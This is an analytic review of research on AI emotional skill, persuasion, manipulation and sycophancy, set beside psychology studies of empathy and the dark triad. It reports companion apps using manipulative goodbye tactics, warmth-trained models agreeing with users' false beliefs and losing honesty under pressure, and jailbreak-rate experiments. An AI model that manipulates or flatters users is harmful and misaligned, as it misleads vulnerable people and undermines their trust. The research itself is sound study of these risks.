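Some of the older literature on social intelligence equated it with manipulation. Salovey and Mayer quote one writer who thought it "boils down to the ability to manipulate the responses of others", and a personnel bureau that prized getting people to do what one wants and even to like doing it. They suggest that such accounts sound manipulative because they leave out one's own and other people's feelings, which may lead people to act more kindly. Studies can test whether people who understand pain well are less willing to cause it, but a positive result would not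 automatically apply to a model, since the restraint may come from sharing the pain rather than from predicting it.

Kindness is not always honest. Salovey and Mayer mention research by Mayer and Gordis in which people giving advice sometimes compromised their honesty to be more supportive. Anyone who defines emotional intelligence to include only prosocial uses of emotional skill would still have to decide whether a comforting lie counts.

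### Predicting people and moving them

A more substantial objection is that models have had little practice at influencing people. Their training may teach them what someone is likely to feel or believe without teaching them how to change it. Developers could let models practise on real people, which would be expensive, or on other models, which may not react as people do. If the objection is right, even a very capable model could be a poor manipulator.

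However, models can predict the effects of many interventions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects on more than 100,000 Americans. GPT-4 simulated how participants would respond under each condition, and the simulated differences had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as that of human forecasters. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, by Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which measure behaviour outside the laboratory, though predictions were harder where ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were involved. Both studies concern groups, and an accurate average may be a poor guide to how one frightened patient will react, which is what the screening assistant has to predict.

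*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) gives the objection more support. Li and Ji had three small models simulate 59,508 real participants in 62 countries, who had either seen one of eleven messages or exercises about climate change or been in a control group. The models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple statistical methods did. But their estimates of the interventions' average effect were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the statistical methods.

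The errors were largest when the models predicted what people did rather than what they believed. Belief and action were barely correlated among the real participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in one model's simulations. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, that model's predictions about attitudes generally moved the right way, while its predictions about action followed no consistent pattern. A model like this might wrongly predict that a patient who agrees that screening is important will turn up for it. These were cheap models, well behind the best of 2026, so the result shows that models can be worse at predicting action than belief, but doesn't show that this weakness is permanent.

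Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in 18,978 text conversations. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's views on political issues by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, Claude and a group of professional fundraisers each asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and Claude raised almost 15 pence more per person. These results make it hard to argue that models cannot move people because they learned from text.

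But the models did not win mainly by reading feelings. They wrote far more than the debaters and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it. People then rated it much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, and somewhat lower on how well it had understood them. Human persuaders who relied on stories, values or attentive listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who could be surveyed again, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

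These results pose a problem for both sides. They refute a general claim that models lack the practice to persuade, but they also show that a model can be very persuasive without relying much on emotional skill. Removing that skill would probably leave this kind of persuasion largely intact. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade with information, so the experiments provide little evidence of how persuasive it would have been if it had played on people's fears.

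Even if the lack of practice is real, it doesn't separate helping from manipulating. A model that has never learned how to make a person panic probably hasn't learned how to calm one either. The objection is a reason to think that today's models are both less dangerous and less useful than their scores on tests of emotion suggest. The lack of practice may also be temporary, because a company with a popular chatbot has a record of which replies kept people talking and could train the next version on it.

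### Skills that only a manipulator needs

Manipulation may also require abilities that emotional support does not. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, argue that deception takes more than persuasiveness, because a deceiver has to identify what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent. A romance scammer needs to do both for months, while a nurse calming a patient needs to do neither. If these abilities are separate from emotional skill, a developer might be able to weaken them in a model without reducing its ability to calm someone.

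That could help against long frauds, which require a false story that holds together for months, but much manipulation takes only one message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested what happens when a companion app answers a user's goodbye with a manipulative line. Such lines increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Some hinted that the user would miss something, which made people curious enough to come back. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes the six tactics in the study, including begging the user not to leave and carrying on as if there had been no goodbye. Five of the six companies studied used such tactics.

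Manipulation can also work without much insight into the particular user, which counts against the premise that it needs the same predictions as support. A stock line can work on enough people to be profitable, though it backfires with others. Users who found a farewell needy or controlling became angry, and often came back only briefly, to object. A model that read users better could have dropped the line for them and kept it for those who stay out of politeness. Emotional intelligence seems to make manipulation more precise rather than possible, so removing it would leave the crude versions available.

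The additional abilities that deception requires also have honest uses. An assistant that explains a scan has to recognise what the patient cannot check herself, so that it can tell her where to get a second opinion. One that helps someone through months of grief has to remember what it said earlier and avoid contradicting it. A novelist's assistant has to keep track of a character's lies. Weakening these abilities in general would make assistants worse at all three tasks, so a developer would need to find something narrower, such as a process inside the model that is active when it plans to mislead a user but not when it writes fiction. Experiments on models' internal activity have begun to test whether they contain anything this specific.

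## What studies of people show about emotional skill and manipulation

People who score well on emotional intelligence are, on average, no more manipulative than others, and by most measures slightly less so. But most of this research measures people's inclination to manipulate, while the inseparability argument is about their ability to, so the finding counts against the argument less than it seems to. The few studies that measure skill and motive separately fit the argument better.

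### Whether skilled people are more manipulative

Psychologists usually study this question by looking at three personality traits known as the dark triad. Machiavellian people believe that manipulating others works, and they put expediency before principle. Narcissistic people have an inflated view of themselves and crave admiration. Psychopathic people are callous and impulsive and feel little remorse. All three traits come in degrees, and most people in these studies have no diagnosis.

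*The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 38 studies. Emotional intelligence had a correlation of −0.29 with Machiavellianism (4,748 people), −0.17 with psychopathy (5,725 people) and 0.02 with narcissism (5,297 people). Ability tests and self-report questionnaires gave similar results.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the idea that emotional intelligence has a dark side. That is fair as a statement about averages, but it allows for many exceptions. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.29 means that about 41% of people with above-average emotional intelligence are also above average in Machiavellianism, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

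The result also depends on how researchers measure the trait. For psychopathy, the correlation was −0.43 when people described themselves on the Dirty Dozen, a twelve-item questionnaire. It was only −0.03 with the Psychopathy Checklist, which a trained assessor fills in from an interview and the person's records.

*Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation* (Austin, Farrelly and colleagues, 2007) introduced a questionnaire about manipulating feelings, because existing measures of emotional intelligence did not cover it. Machiavellian people scored lower on emotional intelligence, both in self-reports and on performance tests, but reported more emotional manipulation. Evidently people can be inclined to manipulate others without being good at reading them.

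Not every study finds that emotionally skilled people manipulate less. Hyde, Grieve and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of emotional intelligence*, asked 765 employees how willing they were to manipulate others' feelings at work. Higher emotional intelligence went with more disingenuous manipulation among women but not among men.

### One skill, two motives

If emotional skill makes kind people kinder and ruthless people more ruthless, the two effects will partly cancel out when averaged. *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (Côté, DeCelles and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea in two studies of people's knowledge of how best to manage emotions.

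In the first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, participants said how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of themselves. They then chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more improved a participant's chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with a strong moral identity treated the group better, especially if they knew a lot about managing emotions.

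In the second study, participants rated statements that measure Machiavellianism, such as "anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble", and reported whether they had done things like publicly embarrass someone at work. The more Machiavellian participants reported treating their colleagues worse, again especially if they knew a lot about managing emotions.

We would expect this pattern if emotional skill serves whatever goal a person already has. However, both studies are correlational, and the second measured mistreatment in general, which includes acts such as humiliating a colleague that may not be attempts to influence them. Nagler and colleagues (2014) studied emotional manipulation itself in 594 people and found that its relationship to emotional skills depended on how narcissistic or psychopathic a person was.

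Agreeableness, which includes cooperativeness and soft-heartedness, may explain why emotionally intelligent people tend to be less manipulative. O'Connor and Athota (2013) tested this explanation with 884 workers. According to Simply Psychology's *Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence*, the more emotionally intelligent workers were less Machiavellian mainly because they were more agreeable. Disagreeable workers who considered themselves emotionally competent could still be very Machiavellian.

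*Associations of the managing the emotions of others MEOS scale with personality* used a questionnaire that separates helpful tactics, such as reassurance and humour, from harmful ones, such as criticism, flattery, sulking and inducing guilt. In online surveys of 369 students and 432 other people, those with high emotional intelligence used the harmful tactics less, and agreeableness largely explained this. In one of the two surveys, the link between emotional intelligence and less use of harmful tactics was weaker among disagreeable people. If agreeableness is what restrains people, emotional intelligence alone offers little protection, because it is only weakly correlated with agreeableness.

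Researchers disagree about whether a distinct group of people combines dark traits with emotional skill. Simply Psychology describes a study by Rico-Bordera and colleagues that found no such group among 1,241 Spanish students and 392 Spanish adults. Heym and colleagues studied 991 people and found a group with both dark traits and high empathy, whom they called "dark empaths". The dark empaths were less aggressive than people with dark traits and low empathy, but still antagonistic. Both results may be right, because the first study measured emotional intelligence and the second measured empathy.

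Much of this evidence is self-reported. A capable manipulator has reason to deny manipulating people, and a vain one may overrate his insight. PsyPost's *Narcissists report high emotional intelligence but perform worse on objective tests* describes such overrating in a study of 222 students at the University of Málaga. The questionnaires also don't measure whether the manipulation worked, so they cannot establish whether skilled manipulators succeed more often.

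### Teaching children about other minds

An experiment on three-year-olds comes closest to a causal test. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding and colleagues (2015) had children hide a sweet under one of two cups while an experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and chose the cup the child pointed to, so a child could win only by lying. The researchers selected 42 children who had told the truth all ten times.

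Researchers randomly assigned some children to six sessions of training in theory of mind and others to exercises that had nothing to do with minds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes one training exercise, in which a child learned that a pencil box did not contain pencils and then had to work out what someone else would expect it to contain. Afterwards, the trained children lied in about six rounds out of ten and the others in fewer than two out of ten, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted for more than a month.

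The children already wanted the sweet, and nobody had encouraged them to lie for it. The training apparently gave them the understanding they needed to do so. This is good evidence that understanding other minds can bring with it a capacity to deceive. But the experiment was small, and it concerned beliefs rather than feelings. The pencil box also showed the children how appearances mislead people, so the training may have been closer to a lesson in deception than its name suggests. Even a clumsy lie worked, because the experimenter always chose the cup the child indicated.

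Other research suggests the link is real but weaker. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, found a correlation of 0.23 between lying and theory of mind across 81 studies of 7,826 children. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Self-control and understanding that people want and know different things predicted growth in lying, but understanding false beliefs, which the pencil box exercise teaches, did not. Lying also predicted later growth in one kind of understanding of emotion, so practice at deceiving people may teach children about them.

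Theory of mind also helps children tell kind lies. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, studied 66 children aged nine and ten who had not told a polite lie about a disappointing present. Some attended four weekly sessions on what characters in stories were thinking, including what one character could say to change another's mind. Two weeks later, these children were more likely than a control group to tell such a lie, but the effect had faded after six months. Better understanding of other minds thus led children to lie selfishly when a sweet was at stake and considerately when the truth might hurt someone.

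### What psychopathy leaves intact

According to a common theory, psychopathic people have normal cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy, so they understand what others feel but are not moved by it. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* notes that this could explain how they charm and manipulate people they do not sympathise with. If the theory is right, psychopathy is a clear human example of emotional understanding without the restraint that affective empathy usually provides.

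The evidence supports only a weaker version of this claim, in which people high in psychopathy are somewhat worse at understanding others' feelings, but the deficit is smaller than in sharing them. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022) combines 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations below comparison groups on affective empathy (sharing others' feelings) and 0.22 below on cognitive empathy (understanding them). If scores follow a bell curve, about 34% of the psychopathic group would exceed the comparison group's average for affective empathy, and about 41% would exceed its average for cognitive empathy.

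Groups defined by antisocial behaviour showed the reverse, with a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (0.43) than in affective empathy (0.11). Many people who harm others evidently do not understand them especially well. According to an earlier version of the paper, however, correlational analyses did not clearly show the contrast between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour.

Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, compared both kinds of empathy across the dark triad, using 14 studies covering 5,328 people. The table shows their correlations beside those Miao and colleagues found for emotional intelligence.

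| Trait | Emotional intelligence (Miao and colleagues) | Cognitive empathy (Shukla and Upadhyay) | Affective empathy (Shukla and Upadhyay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| Psychopathy | −0.17 | −0.23 | −0.35 |

For all three traits, the shortfall is larger in affective than in cognitive empathy. But Shukla and Upadhyay cite earlier research suggesting that empathy questionnaires reflect a person's motivation to empathise more than their skill. So a psychopathic person who scores low on understanding others may be able to understand them but seldom try. Results also depend on who answers the questions. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, parents and teachers report larger deficits in young people with psychopathic traits than the young people report themselves.

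Performance tests avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits did worse. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* found almost no correlation (0.09) between prisoners' psychopathy scores and their ability to recognise emotions from photographs of eyes. *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 studies of people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist and, according to *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, found no consistent or replicable deficit in empathy.

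A brain-imaging experiment described in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* suggests one reason for the confusion. Psychopathic participants who watched videos of hand movements showed less activity than others in brain areas involved in empathy, but the gap shrank when researchers told them to empathise with the person in the video. Their default response may therefore understate their ability to empathise when asked. On balance, psychopathic people probably read others about as well as most people do, or slightly worse, and there is little evidence here that they are unusually perceptive.

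### From people to models

People's motives are independent enough of their skill that those who read feelings well are usually no more manipulative than anyone else. High emotional skill can therefore go together with a reluctance to exploit people, which is encouraging for separation at the level of disposition. But skilled, kind people may still be able to exploit others. An undercover detective, for example, may use the same attentiveness to be a considerate husband and to win a gang's trust. Côté's results and the experiment on children both suggest that people can use this skill for whatever motive they have, which supports inseparability at the level of capability.

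A proper test would give kind, perceptive people a strong reason to manipulate someone and measure how well they did it. Researchers can hardly run a high-stakes version on people, but they can run a similar test on a model by changing its instructions.

The analogy between people and AI models is weakest when it comes to motives. A person's character is fairly stable, so an employer who wants staff to exploit lonely customers has to find people willing to do it. Some will refuse, and others will resign or talk to a newspaper. A model won't resist a new goal in these ways unless it has been trained to refuse. The modest negative correlation between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism in people therefore offers little reassurance about AI, since a model may have emotional skill without any agreeableness beyond what its developers trained into it.

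If people refrain from hurting others partly because they share the pain they would cause, then the developer of a model that understands feelings without sharing them has to find another source of restraint. Such a model may resemble a psychopath in this respect, but psychopathy also involves impulsiveness and a disregard for others in pursuit of one's own ends, and being able to predict feelings doesn't produce either trait.

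The hiding game also suggests that manipulation can arise without a malicious operator. The children started lying because they gained a new understanding in a situation that already rewarded lying. Similarly, if a developer makes a chatbot better at reading its users while still rewarding it for keeping them online, it could start manipulating them even though no one trained it to.

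## Whether a warm manner brings agreement and error with it

Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with users who are wrong. The experiments that found this studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. They are relevant to the dispute because they test whether developers can add a pleasant quality to a model without adding a harmful one. They don't test deliberate manipulation, since nobody told the models to exploit anyone. But if warmth always brought false agreement, any comforting assistant would also mislead people, even if nobody intended it to.

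Warmth and sycophancy can look alike. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less truthful, critical or complete. Suppose a woman who has just lost her job writes that she will put her savings into a friend's restaurant and that it cannot fail. A chatbot can show warmth by saying that losing the job must have been a shock, but it would be sycophantic to call the restaurant a safe bet.

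### Five models trained to sound like a friend

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, published in Nature in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in the voice of a close and supportive friend, while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

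They expected training for warmth to have a side effect because people often avoid contradicting each other when they want to be kind. If warm phrases and evasive answers occur together in human writing, a model trained to use more warm phrases may also give more evasive answers.

The researchers used an automatic measure, SocioT Warmth, to check that the models had become warmer. It uses a small, older model to estimate how likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" rather than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new models warmer.

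The researchers then tested each model on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories, before and after the training. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, which is large given that the original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one might reply that it is fascinating how coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

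In some trials, Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence about the user's mood, relationship with the chatbot or reasons for asking. When the user sounded sad, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. The warm models therefore lost the most accuracy with sad users, who are among the likeliest to want a warm chatbot.

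In other trials, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports that the warm models made 11.0 points more errors than the originals in these trials and 7.6 points more when the user suggested nothing. Only about 3.4 points of the 11-point gap therefore came from the warm models' greater sycophancy.

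### How large the effect is

The 7.43-point average is for plain questions. The abstract of the Nature article gives a larger increase in error rates, 10 to 30 points, which comes from particular models under particular conditions. The preprint breaks the results down into 90 combinations of model, added sentence and user belief, each averaged over the four tests. The loss of accuracy ranges from a quarter of a point, for Llama-8b on plain questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b when a sad user states a false belief.

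Only about a third of the combinations show a loss of more than 10 points, and nearly all of those involve Qwen-32b or Mistral-Small. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, lost roughly 2 to 8 points. "Up to about 30 points" therefore fairly describes the worst cases, but "10 to 30" overstates the typical effect. In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmer chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate", which is easy to mistake for the usual result.

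### Checks on the cause

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

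In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall across conditions. Qwen-32b and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, and Llama-70b improved slightly. If training on these conversations reduced accuracy whatever their style, the cold models should have become worse too.

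The researchers acknowledge that the cold rewrites differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. A concise reply has less room for error, and directness may help a model contradict people. The comparison therefore shows that the warm style did more damage than the cold one, but not whether the friendly tone or the lack of directness caused it.

Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. When users stated false beliefs, the instruction lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. But it made Llama-70b 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, according to the preprint.

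### Whether the training data were to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied to the study in October with *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the study lacked an essential comparison: a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. Fine-tuning a model on long, casual chats may make it worse at short factual questions whatever the tone, because the training material differs so much from the test (a mismatch called distribution shift).

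To test this, they built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained three models with about eight billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They kept the original replies in one version of the data, made every reply warm in another, and matched the tone to the topic in a third. There, replies were direct on factual questions, firm with mistaken users, professional on medical or legal matters, and warm only when someone wanted support.

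Training on the unchanged replies lowered some scores substantially. DeepSeek's mathematics score fell from 82% to 55% after training on unchanged replies and to 59% after training on warm ones. Llama's score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either kind. Four of the eleven tests drew on the same question sets as the Nature study. On these, the models trained on warm replies did at least as well as those trained on unchanged replies in 8 of 12 comparisons. Researchers who only compare models before and after warmth training can therefore attribute to warmth a drop that training on the same conversations with unchanged replies would also have caused.

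This is a fair warning, but it does not overturn the Nature result, because the cold models trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, a higher learning rate and mostly smaller models, all of which could have made forgetting worse. Their comparison also changes more than tone, because a model rewrote the warm replies but not the unchanged ones. If the rewriting improved the replies in other ways, that would hide some of the harm from warmth. Testing cold, unchanged and warm replies in the same models would help settle the matter, but neither team did this.

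Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, where the Nature study had asked for free answers. A model that has to pick A or B cannot soften a correction to the point of omitting it, and Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no loss on the multiple-choice MMLU. Shi and colleagues may therefore have used a format in which the problem rarely appears.

Some of the scores also depend heavily on how the researchers worded their prompts. Before training, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model scored 39% in mathematics in this study and 77% in the preprint. Adding the instruction to be warm raised the 39% to 65%, probably because the long prompt led the model to work through the problems more carefully. When a change of instructions can shift a score this much, a fall of ten points after training is weak evidence of what the model has forgotten.

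Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected an increase, because the untrained Llama already chose the user's answer 96% of the time. In the test, the model gives its opinion on philosophy, politics or language research after a user has stated a view. Many of these questions have no accepted answer, so agreeing with the user is not necessarily an error. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used similar questions and found that an assistant with no special instructions agreed with users 72% to 80% of the time. It also found that more sycophantic personas were less accurate under conversational pressure but had similar general knowledge, much like the warm models in the *Nature* study.

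### Honesty under pressure

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. About 17% concerned emotional support, and the rest covered mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety and responding to mistaken users. They again made a uniformly warm version and one with matched tone. Most of the earlier damage disappeared, even with uniform warmth. For example, Llama lost only one point in mathematics and none on misconceptions. This is their best evidence that unsuitable data caused much of the loss in their first experiment.

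The remaining damage was to honesty under pressure, which a test called MASK measures. The test records a model's answer to a neutral question, then presses the model to contradict it, for instance by requesting a persuasive article for a false claim. The table gives the proportion of 125 cases in which each model was honest.

| Model | Before training | Chats, replies unchanged | Chats, all warm | Chats, matched tone | Task examples, all warm | Task examples, matched tone |
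|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

With the task examples, uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models. Llama's fall from 0.50 to 0.27 is far too large to be chance, but Qwen's fall from 0.31 to 0.22 might be, since there were only 125 cases. These results seem to conflict with the claim that warmth is not the root cause. But this part of the study did not test a neutral tone, so the criticism that Shi and colleagues make of the Nature study also applies here. Llama and DeepSeek also became somewhat less honest with matched tone, which suggests that the examples themselves caused part of the drop.

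Matched tone produced more honesty than uniform warmth in all six comparisons, the most consistent pattern in the table. This is probably partly because a firm reply to a mistaken user usually corrects the mistake, so the matched-tone models were trained to disagree as well as to sound less friendly.

Shi and colleagues scored the models' empathy with six measures, and the uniformly warm version came first in 17 of 18 comparisons with the original and matched versions. Matched tone lowered Qwen's empathy on five of the six measures. A developer who chose matched tone for the sake of honesty might therefore end up with a less comforting assistant.

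Emotional questions made the models more reliable in some ways and less reliable in others. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions, then tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models and versions trained on task examples. Honesty under pressure rose in all six models, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The original Llama sometimes answered an upset user's medical question by referring them to a crisis service, which is a very different failure from agreeing with a false belief.

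### Rewarding empathy directly

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, using a reward based mainly on another model's empathy ratings instead of human judgments. The empathy of its replies to counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, but its accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty on MASK from 26% to 20%. It disagreed with users' opinions in only 3.6% of cases before the training and 3.1% afterwards.

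The reward included a judgment of accuracy, but the judge had no correct answers to check against, so a confident error could score well. This result fits the worry that training for empathy alone weakens honesty, but it is preliminary. The experiment covered one model and one training run, with no comparison run that rewarded something else, and six points on MASK is only seven or eight answers.

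### Disagreeable users, warm replies

If warmth leads to harmful agreement because the two occur together in the training data, changing the data should weaken the link. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on harmful compliance, a model's willingness to help with requests it should refuse. In ordinary conversations, users are mostly polite and the assistant does what they ask. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the replies to be warm and calming, so the model was trained on examples of an assistant that stays friendly without giving in.

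They chose disagreeable users after a pilot study in which they trained Llama on ten sets of dialogues, each with users who were high or low in one of five broad personality traits. The set with disagreeable users led to the fewest successful jailbreaks, which are requests that get a model to provide something harmful. They then compared different ways of rewriting the same conversations on four small models. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests that succeeded.

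| Model | Before training | Warm replies only | Disagreeable users only | Disagreeable users and warm, calming replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 56.3 | 22.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 26.7 |

The combined method beat ordinary warmth training on all four models. But the difference for Qwen could have been chance, and only Llama's met the stricter standard Cheung and Yang set to account for making several comparisons. Llama had almost no safety training to begin with, so it had the most room to improve. In a second test with 265 more varied attacks, the combined method again did better on three models but worse on Qwen, where 37.7% of replies were harmful, compared with 32.1% after ordinary warmth training.

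All four models remained warmer than before training, according to a version of the SocioT measure. Llama and Mistral were less warm than after ordinary warmth training, while Qwen was warmer. The measure is a weak guide to how comforting people find a reply, so a developer who wants to comfort people needs more than phrases that a friend might use. When Shi and colleagues compared the measure with human judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic, it agreed in only 31% of cases, fewer than expected from guessing.

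The combined method also did not remove the tension entirely, because making the assistant warmer undid some of the safety that disagreeable users provided. On three of the four models, jailbreaks succeeded more often with the combined method than when the researchers changed only the users' messages. Adding the warm replies raised SmolLM3's jailbreak rate from 18% to 42%, slightly above its original rate.

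Results were better in a third experiment, which used 1,000 conversations about mental health. The combined method produced less harmful compliance than ordinary warmth training on both tests and all four models. Mistral's rate on the jailbreak test, for instance, was 53% with the combined method and 61% with ordinary warmth training. This matters because companies that build emotional-support chatbots are likely to train on similar conversations.

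### Scoring safety by stock phrases

The safety figures are less reliable than they look because of how Cheung and Yang counted refusals. A program searched each reply for about thirty phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted it as harmful if it found none. This method would count a reply as harmful if it gently changed the subject without using one of these phrases, and as safe if it apologised and then helped.

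This is a particular problem when comparing styles, because training a model to be more apologetic could improve its score without making it safer. In one published example, the new model's reply is harmless but not a firm refusal. It apologises, says it is not quite sure what the user means, and offers to help if the user explains further.

Cheung and Yang describe their method as working without safety labels, but they told the model that rewrote the replies to refuse harmful requests where needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe ideas. Those instructions may explain some of the benefit, but they can't explain all of it, because the version that changed only the users' messages also reduced jailbreaks.

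Cheung and Yang's results also differ from the Nature study's, in which warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate twenty times higher than Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open-weight models, which may have undone more of the models' earlier safety training. Even so, ordinary warmth training reduced jailbreaks in Llama and Mistral. The evidence that warmth makes models more compliant with dangerous requests is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them less accurate.

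In the paper's breakdown by type of harm, Llama complied with 70% of requests for help with deception and manipulation after training with disagreeable users, compared with 97% after the alternative training. That alternative probably used ordinary empathetic dialogues rather than warm rewrites, because the averages in this breakdown match those from an earlier experiment in the paper. After training with disagreeable users, Llama still helped with most of these requests.

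### Measuring the link inside the models

Cheung and Yang also looked for the link between warmth and compliance in the models' internal activity, the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. To find a direction for warmth, they took the average activity for warm replies to people seeking support and subtracted the average for neutral replies. They found a direction for compliance in the same way, using harmful requests that the original Llama had accepted or refused.

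They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Ignoring the sign, a cosine of 1 means the directions lie along the same line, so moving the model along one also moves it along the other. A cosine of 0 means the two are unrelated. If warmth training makes models compliant because the directions overlap, a safer method should reduce the overlap.

The combined method gave a lower cosine than ordinary warmth training in three of the four models, but the differences were tiny, such as 0.026 compared with 0.029 in Llama. In Qwen, the combined method's cosine was higher, at 0.051 compared with 0.037. Two random directions in models of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.01 to 0.02, so most of these values indicate almost no relationship.

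More seriously, the cosine does not track behaviour. Ordinary warmth training lowered it from 0.049 to 0.021 in SmolLM3 and from 0.074 to 0.037 in Qwen, yet jailbreaks succeeded more often in both. Under the proposed explanation, they should have succeeded less often. Cheung and Yang call this analysis exploratory, and it gives little reason to believe that their method works by separating the two directions.

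### A default that developers can change

A model can become warmer without becoming less reliable, as one of Shi and colleagues' experiments shows. They told Llama to put accuracy first and to be supportive where appropriate, but never to agree with a wrong claim out of warmth. Compared with an instruction to be brief and unemotional, this raised its empathy score from 3.47 to 3.78 and its honesty under pressure from 50% to 85%. Its scores also improved on eight of the nine other tests, while safety was almost unchanged.

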